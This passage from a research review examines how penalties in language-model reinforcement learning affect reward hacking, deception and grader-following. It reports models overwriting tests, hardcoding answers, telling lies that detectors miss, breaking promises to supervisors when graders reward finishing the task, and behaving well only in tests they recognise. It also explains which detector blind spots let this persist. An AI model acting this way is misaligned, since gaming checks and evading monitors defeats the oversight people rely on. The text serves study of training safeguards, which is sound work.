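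The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were almost right. One, for example, reached the correct result but gave it in the wrong format. GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so it makes the correct steps in a wrong answer less likely along with the mistake. When the researchers reduced the penalty on the words in wrong answers that most resembled the right answers, accuracy improved in models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Removing all negative updates lowered average accuracy by 1.3% in the model they tested, compared with leaving them unchanged.

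The damage can be much greater in longer tasks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The probability of correct answers stayed flat for about the first 60 steps and declined slowly over the next 60, though the reward rose throughout. The probability then fell sharply, and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer, so penalising those answers also penalised good searches. The researchers added a correction that acts only when the probability of a response falls, and only on the words that caused the fall. It prevented the collapse and improved results over ordinary GRPO by 45% in a model with 3 billion weights and 37% in one with 7 billion.

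Several papers from 2026 also link collapse to negative updates that are too strong or too frequent. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) finds that negative updates outweigh positive ones during almost all of the training of search agents, and proposes rebalancing the two. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two runs with the same settings, both of which gave negative updates extra weight. One run stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about step 78. Two runs are too few to show how common collapse is, but they do show that a single successful run doesn't prove that a setting is safe.

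Much like rejected answers in DPO, answers from an older version of the model cause problems because training can keep making them less likely long after the current model has almost stopped giving them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that this excessive suppression comes before collapse, and proposes blocking the harmful updates.

Mouiche and Bahi's gating method for DPO weakens the push against a rejected answer once that answer has become unlikely. On a model with 410 million weights, ordinary DPO lowered the log probability of preferred answers by 11.9, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. With gating, their log probability rose by 1.2 or 1.3, depending on the version. The log probability of unrelated answers fell by between 1.4 and 3.9 with gating, compared with 27.6 under ordinary DPO. The gap between preferred and rejected answers grew by about 8.5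 to 8.9 with gating and 14.5 without it. DPO's objective rewards only this gap, so ordinary DPO would look more successful by that measure. Gating also reduced squeezing in tests on models with up to 7 billion weights.

### Evidence that negative updates help

Zhu and colleagues separated GRPO's two kinds of update and trained models on mathematics problems with only one of them. One version learned only from correct answers, which training made more likely. The other learned only from wrong answers, which training made less likely. They measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts was correct. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of problems:

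| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

A model that never received a reward for a correct answer did almost as well as one trained with GRPO, and its answers stayed more varied. The model that learned only from correct answers became more accurate on the first attempt but could no longer find some solutions that the original model could. Results on harder competition problems were similar, though some differences were only one or two problems.

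This seems to contradict the earlier result that only the differences between rewards matter. Giving 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones differs from giving 0 and −1 only by a constant, so the expected updates should be the same. But real training uses a limited sample of answers. Rewarding one correct answer makes it more probable and all the others less probable, including correct answers outside the sample. Penalising one wrong answer makes all the others more probable, in proportion to their existing probability. These differences cancel out on average but can still build up over many steps, and training usually makes several updates from the same sample, which adds to them.

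The same shift in probability that helped here favoured the subtle cheat in the three-answer example. It helps in mathematics because a program can check the final answer, so training makes nearly every wrong answer it samples less likely, and the probability tends to go to right ones. The base model could also already solve 97% of the problems when given 256 attempts, so correct answers had some probability before training. Zhu and colleagues describe penalising wrong answers as refining what a model already knows rather than teaching it something new. Such training would probably do less for a model that hardly ever gave a good answer, and could make misbehaviour worse if the detector missed a common form of it.

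The effect of a penalty also depends on which wrong answers are penalised. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) finds that models learn more from wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and cites a 2025 result by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach more than random mistakes. But penalising near misses is also most likely to make correct answers less probable, because the two have so much in common. The mathematics experiments with GRPO suggest that developers can keep some of the benefit by penalising the shared steps less instead of discarding the answer.

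## Penalties that depend on a detector, and the misbehaviour it misses

When a detector catches nearly every case of misbehaviour, a penalty can make the misbehaviour itself rare. Penalties work much less well when the detector reliably misses one kind of misbehaviour, and testing the detector before training often doesn't reveal such a gap. In the experiments in this section, researchers measured the true rate of misbehaviour separately, for example with hidden tests, so they could distinguish a real reduction from a drop in detected cases. Developers who penalise a model's written reasoning also risk hiding misbehaviour without reducing it.

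### Near-perfect detection

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a flaw in the scoring. The prompt names the function that will test the solution, so the model can replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name. Valid code earns a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3.0. The researchers also run the original tests separately to identify hacks, meaning answers that pass only the model's own tests.

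The same three researchers tried an earlier version of this experiment in 2025, with three training runs per condition. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the flaw during training, usually within 80 to 100 steps. The finished models hacked in 79% of their answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway.

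The researchers then used the original tests as a perfect detector and subtracted 3.0 from the reward for every hack. The finished models hacked about 0% of the time and solved more problems than models trained without the flaw. The penalty lowered the true rate of hacking in the training setting, the first of the three meanings of "underlying rate".

*Countdown-Code* had a similar result on a different task, reaching a target number using arithmetic. Without a penalty, the most susceptible model ended up hacking more than 96% of the time. Flat penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 brought this below 20%. With these penalties, a hack still earned more than an honest failure, but that did little harm here because the model could solve most of the puzzles honestly and earn the full reward of 1.

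Larger penalties also lowered hacking on two sets of programming problems that the training did not include. On HumanEval, hacks had made up 0.38 of the solutions that passed the tests the model could see, and the larger penalties cut this share to 0.15. On LeetCodeDataset, the share dropped from 0.14 to 0.03. In most of these hacks, the model wrote the expected answers into its solution instead of editing the test file, which was the form of hacking the developers had penalised. The penalty therefore seems to have weakened a tendency broader than test editing. It did not remove that tendency, because the 0.15 rate on HumanEval was still above the model's rate of 0.03 before any of this training.

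Forbidding the hack in the prompt suppressed it faster than a penalty did, but the stricter of two wordings also reduced the rate of real solutions to zero.

### Dropping flagged answers

Developers can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, but this proved less reliable. In the 2025 experiment, models trained this way with a perfect detector hacked 0.9% of the time, slightly more than models trained with a penalty. When Wong and colleagues repeated this with ten runs, hacking emerged in four, even though no hack had ever contributed to training.

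This happened because the researchers did not count an answer as a hack if it replaced the tests and also solved the problem. Such answers stayed in training and earned the full reward, which made replacing the tests more common, including in answers that did not solve the problem. A penalty is less vulnerable to this because it lowers the probability of answers that replace the tests without solving the problem, and much of that effect carries over to similar answers.

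Dropping also did worse with imperfect detectors. In the 2025 experiment, four runs with dropping ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one run with a penalty. But at the same detector accuracy, models trained with dropping solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems, probably because false alarms do less damage when a wrongly flagged answer is only dropped. Penalising that answer makes the model less likely to write good code.

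That advantage lets developers use a very sensitive detector. Wong and colleagues tried this on medical questions that each came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned half as much reward as a correct answer. Their detector caught 75% of the hacks but also flagged 48% of the other answers, which would make it a poor basis for a penalty. They dropped everything it flagged and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. Hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the faulty reward, and performance fell by only 1.2 points.

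Dropping hacked examples works best before the model learns to hack. In *Countdown-Code*, the model did not find the hack when it was trained with reinforcement learning alone. It learned the hack from supervised fine-tuning, in which about 1.2% of the example answers were hacks. When the researchers removed those examples before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other method they tried. This approach requires a reliable check that is run once on every example.

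### Realistic detectors and random errors

Outside such experiments, developers rarely have a perfect detector. Wong and colleagues tested two realistic ones, using ten runs for each setup. The first was a classifier that read the model's internal activity and was trained on examples of deception unrelated to programming. On programming answers, it caught 51% of hacks and flagged about 10% of answers that weren't hacks. The second was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model that read each answer and gave it a suspicion score. It caught 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of answers that weren't hacks.

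Whichever detector the penalty used, most runs still ended in hacking, meaning that hacks outnumbered correct answers or the model had almost stopped producing correct answers. The penalties also hindered learning. Models penalised by the larger model were only slightly better at programming than before training, and those penalised by the classifier were slightly worse.

For comparison, the researchers simulated detectors with random errors by flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels, so the detectors were 90% or 70% accurate. Both reduced hacking and preserved programming skill at least as well as the realistic detectors, although the larger detector model had been 86% accurate before training. A detector with random errors misses every kind of hack equally often, so a model can't avoid detection more often by switching from one kind to another.

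How well a model should do against random errors is a matter of arithmetic. A hack that the detector misses earns 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.5. The penalty is 3.0, so with a 90% accurate detector the average reward for a hack is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

By the time hacking usually starts to rise quickly, the model solves about 35% of the problems it attempts honestly, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 on average. If the detector also wrongly penalises a tenth of honest attempts, this falls by 0.3 to 1.25, which is still more than a hack earns. With a 70% accurate detector, a hack earns more on average (3.5 − 0.7 × 3.0 = 1.4) than an honest attempt (1.55 − 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.65).

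| Detector | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% accurate, random errors | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 90% accurate overall, but always misses this kind of hack | 3.5 | about 1.25 |

Hacking should still increase a model's expected reward against the 70% detector. This detector did no worse than the realistic ones, but that reflects their poor performance more than its effectiveness.

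A larger penalty can compensate for random errors. If the detector's accuracy is a and the penalty is P, honest attempts earn more than hacks when

P × (2a − 1) > 1.95

At 90% accuracy, the penalty has to exceed about 2.4, and at 70% it has to exceed about 4.9. At 50%, which is no better than guessing, no penalty is large enough. In this calculation, a larger penalty can make up for less certain detection, whereas research on crime finds that certainty deters more than severity.

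A harsher penalty can't make up for a detector that always misses one kind of hack, because that hack earns 3.5 whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty even makes the hack more attractive relative to honest attempts, which lose more from each false alarm. The subtle cheat in the earlier example with three answers was a hack of this kind. It went unpenalised and eventually displaced the other answers.

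The averages also hide differences between problems. With the 90% detector, an honest attempt at a problem the model solves with probability s earns 0.2 + 3s on average, and a hack earns 0.8. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so hacking is still the better choice on any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time. One of the three runs with this detector in 2025 ended in heavy hacking. Hacks in that run earned more on average than the 0.5 that most failed attempts earned, so training made them more common even though the detector caught most of them. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4.0 would have reduced the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have increased the punishment for each false alarm.

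If hacking raises the model's reward mainly on problems it can't solve, training on easier problems should reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues found that it does, even without a penalty. On their standard problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, every unpenalised run ended in hacking. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, 60% of runs ended in hacking, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set hardly changed the result, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

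### How detection rates change during training

Several of these detectors became less reliable during training. Wong and colleagues also trained models to write short biographies, using a reward that gave too much weight to the number of facts. Without penalties, the models learned to fill the biographies with invented facts, and the share of claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%. A classifier caught 68% of such answers in advance testing, but only about 30% of those that appeared after hacking emerged. Penalties based on the classifier barely reduced the hacking, even after the researchers improved other parts of the setup.

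In the programming task, the accuracy of the larger model that triggered the penalty fell by 43% over the first three runs. Three other language models that had played no part in training judged the same answers, and their accuracy fell by 30 to 34%. Keeping a second detector out of training therefore does not make it an independent measure of the true rate of misbehaviour. If it is similar to the first, it will probably miss many of the same cases.

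Penalties from more capable judges were more effective at reducing hacking, though tests beforehand would not have identified those judges. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about equally accurate on a fixed set of answers, at 85% and 86%. But training with penalties from GLM 5.1 led to less hacking, and the resulting models solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. In the biography task, the most important changes were a more capable judge and a lower threshold for flagging answers. Together with easier subjects, these changes reduced hacking by 86 percentage points, while the original judge had not reduced it at all.

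Training the detector on examples of the specific misbehaviour also helps. When the researchers trained a classifier on hacks from three earlier runs and repeated those runs with a penalty based on it, hacking did not break out in any of them. The penalty also suppressed hacking in new runs, but in those runs the model's internal activity changed in ways that made the classifier less reliable. Few developers could afford to complete a large training run just to collect hacks and then repeat it.

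Checking the true rate of hacking is not enough, because a detector can get worse even when that rate is low. In one run, an oversensitive classifier flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them honest, and almost none by the end. The model never hacked, so both the visible rate and the true rate looked excellent. But the classifier's detection rate on a fixed collection of hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had started hacking later, the classifier would have missed about half of the hacks.

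### Lies that a detector misses

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case in which misbehaviour is rewarded more than good behaviour unless someone notices it. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has.

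Cundy and Gleave simulated two kinds of labellers who compare pairs of replies. Cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't recognise it, while expensive ones always prefer the truth. A lie detector, trained on 5% of the examples, was used to choose which replies went to the expensive labellers. To represent the labellers' preferences, Cundy and Gleave assigned 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. These points determined which reply in each pair the labellers were likely to choose. A reward model learned to predict those choices, so the model being trained did not receive the points directly.

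If the detector missed lies at random and caught a share d of them, the average lie would earn

2 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 2 − 3d

A truthful reply always gets a reward of 1, so lying would earn less on average than telling the truth once the detector caught more than a third of lies. But in the experiments, models trained with GRPO gave deceptive replies more than 85% of the time when the detection rate was below about 70 to 75%.

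The two figures differ because a detection rate is an average over the lies in a particular collection. Suppose a detector catches 70% of those lies and always misses the other 30%. If a model tells only the kind of lie the detector misses, its detection rate is zero, and each lie earns 2 points instead of the 1 point for the truth. GRPO can lead a model to such lies because it trains the model on its own replies. Consistent with this explanation, a reward model that predicted the points more accurately generally led to more deception, because it had learned the labellers' mistakes better.

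Cundy and Gleave found three conditions that favoured honest models:

- **A high detection rate.** With GRPO and a detector that caught 95% of lies, about 8% of the finished model's replies were lies, compared with 93% when the detector caught 57%.
- **A strong pull towards the starting model.** With a detection rate of about 70%, deception fell towards zero as the researchers increased β, the setting that keeps a model close to its starting point. At low values, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. With a detection rate of about 90%, β mattered much less.
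- **Training on fixed pairs of replies.** With DPO, which doesn't use new replies from the model, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The model sees only one truthful and one deceptive reply to each question, which gives it little chance to learn which lies the detector misses.

The second condition depends on the starting model being honest, as the one in these experiments mostly was. A strong pull towards a dishonest starting model would preserve its dishonesty.

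The detector caught about 68% of lies when the researchers set it to flag one truthful reply in a thousand, and about 91% when they allowed one in a hundred. Nine extra false alarms per thousand truthful replies could therefore make the difference between a mostly deceptive model and a mostly honest one. Developers who pay for each review have a reason to choose the setting with fewer false alarms, but with GRPO that choice could make the model more deceptive.

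Some of the deception could still be found afterwards. The lies of the model trained with the 57% detector mostly scored just low enough to escape the penalty, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave measured the true rate of deception with a separate language model that had access to the background facts and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Their results come from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion weights, so the 70% and 90% thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

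### The strength of the penalty

Wong and colleagues penalised answers flagged by an imperfect detector, varying the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct solution and varying how readily the detector flagged answers. Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking. Hacking was still rewarded overall after the penalty, so the model did not need to escape detection. Larger and more frequent penalties reduced hacking. When the detector was the internal classifier, they also tended to make it less reliable, although this correlation was weak (0.24, compared with 0.65 for the reduction in hacking).

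The strongest penalties could also stop the model from learning the task. When the penalty rose with the suspicion score, up to twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning the model produced almost no correct answers. At that level, the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for correctness, so training depended more on what the detector flagged than on whether the code worked. Collapse was otherwise rare, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 training runs, including two without a detector.

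*hacktrace*, from October 2026, gives the clearest figures on strength. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, received a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight multiplied by a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The researchers compared two detectors that read the model's internal activity. One did so while the model was writing its code. The other first asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and supplied the answer "Yes". These were the shares of passing solutions that were cheats on new problems, during the first 120 steps of one version of the training:

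| Weight of the penalty | Detector that reads activity during writing | Detector that adds a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% |

With a penalty weight of 1 or less, a cheat earns at least as much reward as an honest failure. This mattered more here than in *Countdown-Code* because the problems were harder. Even with strong penalties, only 27 to 32% of attempts were honest solutions that passed the visible tests, and 16 to 17% also passed the hidden ones, compared with 3 to 6% without a penalty. Strong penalties therefore made the model better at the task as well as less likely to cheat.

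A short run can mislead about which detector is better. With a weight of 1, the two detectors were only nine percentage points apart in the table. When the researchers continued training to 260–360 steps, cheating was 0% with the first detector and 51% with the second. At a weight of 10, cheating stayed below 1% with both detectors when the researchers had trained the detectors on the same, more complete labels.

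### The choice of detector

The text-based classifier in *hacktrace*, with which 46% of passing solutions were cheats, shows how far the visible rate can depart from the true rate. After 240 steps, 339 of the 344 cheats had a suspicion score below one half. If the developers had used one half as their threshold, the detection rate would have been 5 ÷ 344, or about 1.5%. Leaving out false alarms, the visible rate would have been

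46% × 1.5% = 0.7%

The developers would have concluded that the penalty had almost eliminated cheating. A different detector, which read the model's internal activity and had no role in that run, flagged 96% of the same cheats. This is a better outcome than in Wong and colleagues' experiment, where the unused judges missed many of the same hacks. Those judges all read the same text, whereas the *hacktrace* detectors used different kinds of evidence, which may be why one caught cheats that the other missed.

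Tests before training gave little warning of this failure. The text-based classifier rated a cheating solution as more suspicious than an honest solution to the same problem 95% of the time. Another simple classifier, which used the program's structure and the test values that appeared in it, did so 98.5% of the time. Despite this small difference, cheating was only 1.2% after 240 steps with a penalty based on the second classifier. A version that used only the test values let through 10.5% by step 120.

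These results and those of Wong and colleagues suggest that developers should judge a detector by what happens when they train against it, and by how much its mistakes differ from other detectors' mistakes. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples helps to reject bad detectors, but it doesn't reliably rank the good ones. Detectors that read internal activity worked well in *hacktrace* but badly in most of the programming runs by Wong and colleagues. The *hacktrace* detectors had learned from more than 100,000 labelled attempts at the same kind of task, whereas the weaker classifier had learned from other tasks.

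### Penalties that change during training

All the penalties described so far target misbehaviour that the developers could describe in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to penalise new kinds of misbehaviour as they appeared. They trained a model with 35 billion weights for 200 steps on two tasks that no program can check, counselling patients and writing stories. A reward model trained on people's preferences scored the answers.

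Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Each time, it could add one new penalty as a written description. A third model checked every answer against the current list, and each match subtracted 0.5 from the reward. The system removed a penalty once no sampled answer triggered it.

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit is harmful in a single response, but both show that the model had learned what the reward model scored highly instead of how to write a good answer. More than 90% of the unpenalised model's counselling replies had at least one of the 20 habits the system had found, and the average reply had more than four. With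 penalties, the average was below two.

The less common habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system dropped their penalties. The most common ones became much rarer but persisted at low rates until the end. In contrast, when a penalty acts on a single answer among a few, common answers decline fastest. The two results are compatible because a habit that starts at a high rate has further to fall.

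The fall in the number of habits is only a change in the visible rate, since the same judge applied the penalties and counted the habits. Separate benchmarks give a better estimate of quality:

| | Counselling, best point | Counselling, end | Stories, best point | Stories, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

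The reward model gave the unpenalised model's answers higher scores on both tasks, although they did worse on the benchmarks. A developer who watched only the reward would therefore have chosen the worse model. Stopping training at its best point would have avoided part of the damage without any penalties. In counselling, it would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45 points that separated the two models at the end of training.

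The method still depends on a detector, because the second model has to detect a habit before it can describe it. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as quickly with the evolving penalties as without them until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. Baldo and colleagues looked for habits that recur across many answers, so rare but serious misbehaviour might never appear often enough among 32 sampled answers to receive a penalty.

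## Whether suppressed behaviour returns in new situations or after more training

A penalty with a good detector can make misbehaviour rare in training, but developers also need it to stay rare on different tasks and after further training. The evidence on new tasks is mixed. In Countdown-Code, penalising test edits also reduced other kinds of cheating on unfamiliar programming problems, but some models behave well or badly depending on which behaviour they expect to earn a high score. The evidence on further training is more direct, because researchers have suppressed a bad habit, retrained the model and measured how much of it returned.

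### Models that follow the grader

Suppose one model has learned to be honest and another has learned to do whatever is rewarded by its grader, the person or program that scores its outputs. If the grader rewards honesty, the two models give the same answers throughout training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the habit of following the grader "reward-seeking" and describes a way to measure it.

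They change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might suspect a test. The researchers instead train the model on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treat the preference as an established fact. In one set of documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the language Python) and the developer's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

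grader gap = share of list comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the grader wants ordinary loops

The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that sides with the leadership. Using two copies matters because documents about list comprehensions might lead any model to use them more often in code.

The researchers applied this method to several stages of an OpenAI training run for o3 that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

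The same method gave a more worrying result for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
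| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model that believed honesty would be rewarded was more honest than either early model, but its honesty depended almost entirely on that belief. Developers who tested only this model would have missed that dependence.

These results show why a penalty might not carry over to new situations, but they don't show what a penalty does, because nobody had penalised the o3 models for breaking promises. A model that acts on what its grader seems to reward could learn from a penalty that this grader penalises lying, without becoming less likely to lie when no grader is present or when a different one seems to reward something else.

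Not all models seem to develop this tendency. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the growing gap in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The difference may come from how much reinforcement learning each model received or from the tasks it involved, but two training runs are too few to tell.

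### Why a tendency spreads during training

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if nobody meant to reward it. The trait only has to appear more often in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by some weight, then

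change in average trait = covariance of weight and trait ÷ average weight + transmission

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Transmission covers changes in the trait within the answers themselves, not changes in how common each answer is.

For example, suppose a model speculates about its grader in 20% of its answers. Those answers get an average reward of 0.8 and the others get 0.5, so the overall average is 0.56. If a training step multiplies each answer's probability by 1 plus half its advantage (its reward minus the overall average), the answers with speculation get an average weight of 1.12 and the others 0.97. The share with speculation rises to 0.20 × 1.12, or 22.4%. It would rise by the same amount if speculation didn't improve the answers and just happened to occur in good ones.

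*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on patterns in a model's internal activity as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. One version of the experiment held the trait scores fixed, so that only selection could change the average score. It tracked one pattern that initially correlated with high rewards, one that correlated with low rewards and one that was neutral. The initial correlation matched the direction of the change in the average score, but predicted its size less well.

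If the grader notices every lie during training, a penalty for lying doesn't favour "never lie" over "don't lie when a grader would notice", because both earn the same reward. Which of them spreads depends on other things, such as how common each was at the start.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in only one of ten environments is reinforced only there, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all ten. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first. If this holds for real models, adding more kinds of task could make a penalty carry over less well to new situations, although variety is also a standard remedy for behaviour learned too narrowly.

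These ideas are still at an early stage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Discussion of this question has so far relied mostly on qualitative argument, and the framework is meant to settle it with measurements. In principle, a developer could then see whether a penalty was acting on lying itself or on something that happened to accompany it.

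### Models that recognise a test

To find out whether a penalty works in new situations, researchers usually build test scenarios and count how often the model misbehaves. A low count is hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test:

| | Tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in real use | Misbehaviour in tests |
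| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Afterwards, if the model misbehaves less | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Afterwards, if the model recognises more tests | 90% | 20% | 2% |

The arithmetic is the same as for a detector that starts to miss more cases. But here checking the unflagged outputs does not help, because the model did behave well in the tests it recognised.

Højmark and colleagues give examples of models responding to the test instead of the task. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. A simple tally would count both as models that don't follow graders. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how often this happens.

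Reading the model's written reasoning gives only a partial check. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30 to 32% of attempts but chose the action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so they took at least some of those actions without mentioning the grader. Tools that read the model's internal activity may help. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI developer Anthropic in which such a tool found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

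Test recognition has already complicated results on training against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. According to Højmark and colleagues, the anti-scheming training that Bronson Schoen and colleagues carried out in 2025 transferred significantly worse to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Later work also concludes that the effect of this training lasts well, because further training for ability weakened it only slightly. But a model that recognised the tests both before and after the further training would also have shown low rates of scheming both times. To rule this out, researchers would need scenarios that the model can't distinguish from real use, or a way to change its belief that it is being tested, much as the invented documents change its beliefs about graders.

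### Penalties tied to one form of request

A model can also restrict a behaviour to one kind of situation without reasoning about graders, much as Bouton and Schepers's rats stopped pressing a lever only in the chamber where pressing it brought shocks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, produced this pattern deliberately. They rewarded the open model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same kind of request in plain words.

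After 60 training steps, the share of harmful answers to new requests written as mathematics had risen from 8% to 82%. It rose somewhat for requests rewritten as computer code, and barely for plain requests. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that the model was safe. The experiment shows that a model can learn to avoid a behaviour where it is penalised and keep it elsewhere. It doesn't show that penalties normally work so narrowly, because the researchers were rewarding the behaviour when requests were written as mathematics.

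### Early evidence from inside a small model

The effect of further training probably depends on what the earlier training changed inside the model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied this in GPT2-medium, a small and now very old model that readily continues certain prompts with insults and obscenities.

They first looked for the parts of the model that produce such text. Each layer of the model contains thousands of pairs of vectors, or lists of numbers. The layer compares the first vector in each pair, the key, with the model's current internal state. The more closely the two match, the more of the second vector, the value, the layer adds to that state, which makes certain words more likely. The researchers found that some value vectors promoted toxic words. Subtracting one of these from the final layer lowered the average toxicity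 score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic value vectors barely changed, and every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Together, these small changes shifted the model's internal state so that it no longer matched the keys of the toxic vectors very well. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and showed that reactivating the vectors brought the toxic text back.

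The most convincing part of this result is that the toxic vectors still worked when something triggered them. The small change in the weights is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, even when it teaches a model something new. The result covers only DPO, so it may not apply to penalties in reinforcement learning.

Later work supports the general idea that a visible behaviour can fade faster than its internal basis. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through ten generations of models, with later models learning from number sequences instead of text about owls. The share of answers showing the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. A classifier that read the models' internal activity still registered 47 to 58% of the original teacher's level, depending on the layer. Nobody penalised the trait,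 however, and the two measures are not strictly comparable. A model may need a fairly strong internal tendency before it mentions owls at all, in which case the mentions would disappear first.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal may still be able to give a harmful answer if something gets it past the opening. Training the model to recover from answers that have already begun to go wrong might make the suppression last.

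### Two models trained to misbehave

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to suppress a behaviour and then tried to bring it back. They first trained models to misbehave, so they knew exactly what the bad behaviour was and which examples had produced it.

The researchers trained one kind of model to cheat on multiple-choice questions. They took 2,000 questions and gave 80% of them a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a supposed statement by a senior researcher or a piece of code from a grading program. In the example answers, the model notices the hint partway through its reasoning and ends with the wrong option. To measure hint-following, the researchers gave the trained model 200 new questions, each with and without a hint, and counted how often the hint changed a correct answer to the wrong one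 it pointed to. Training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

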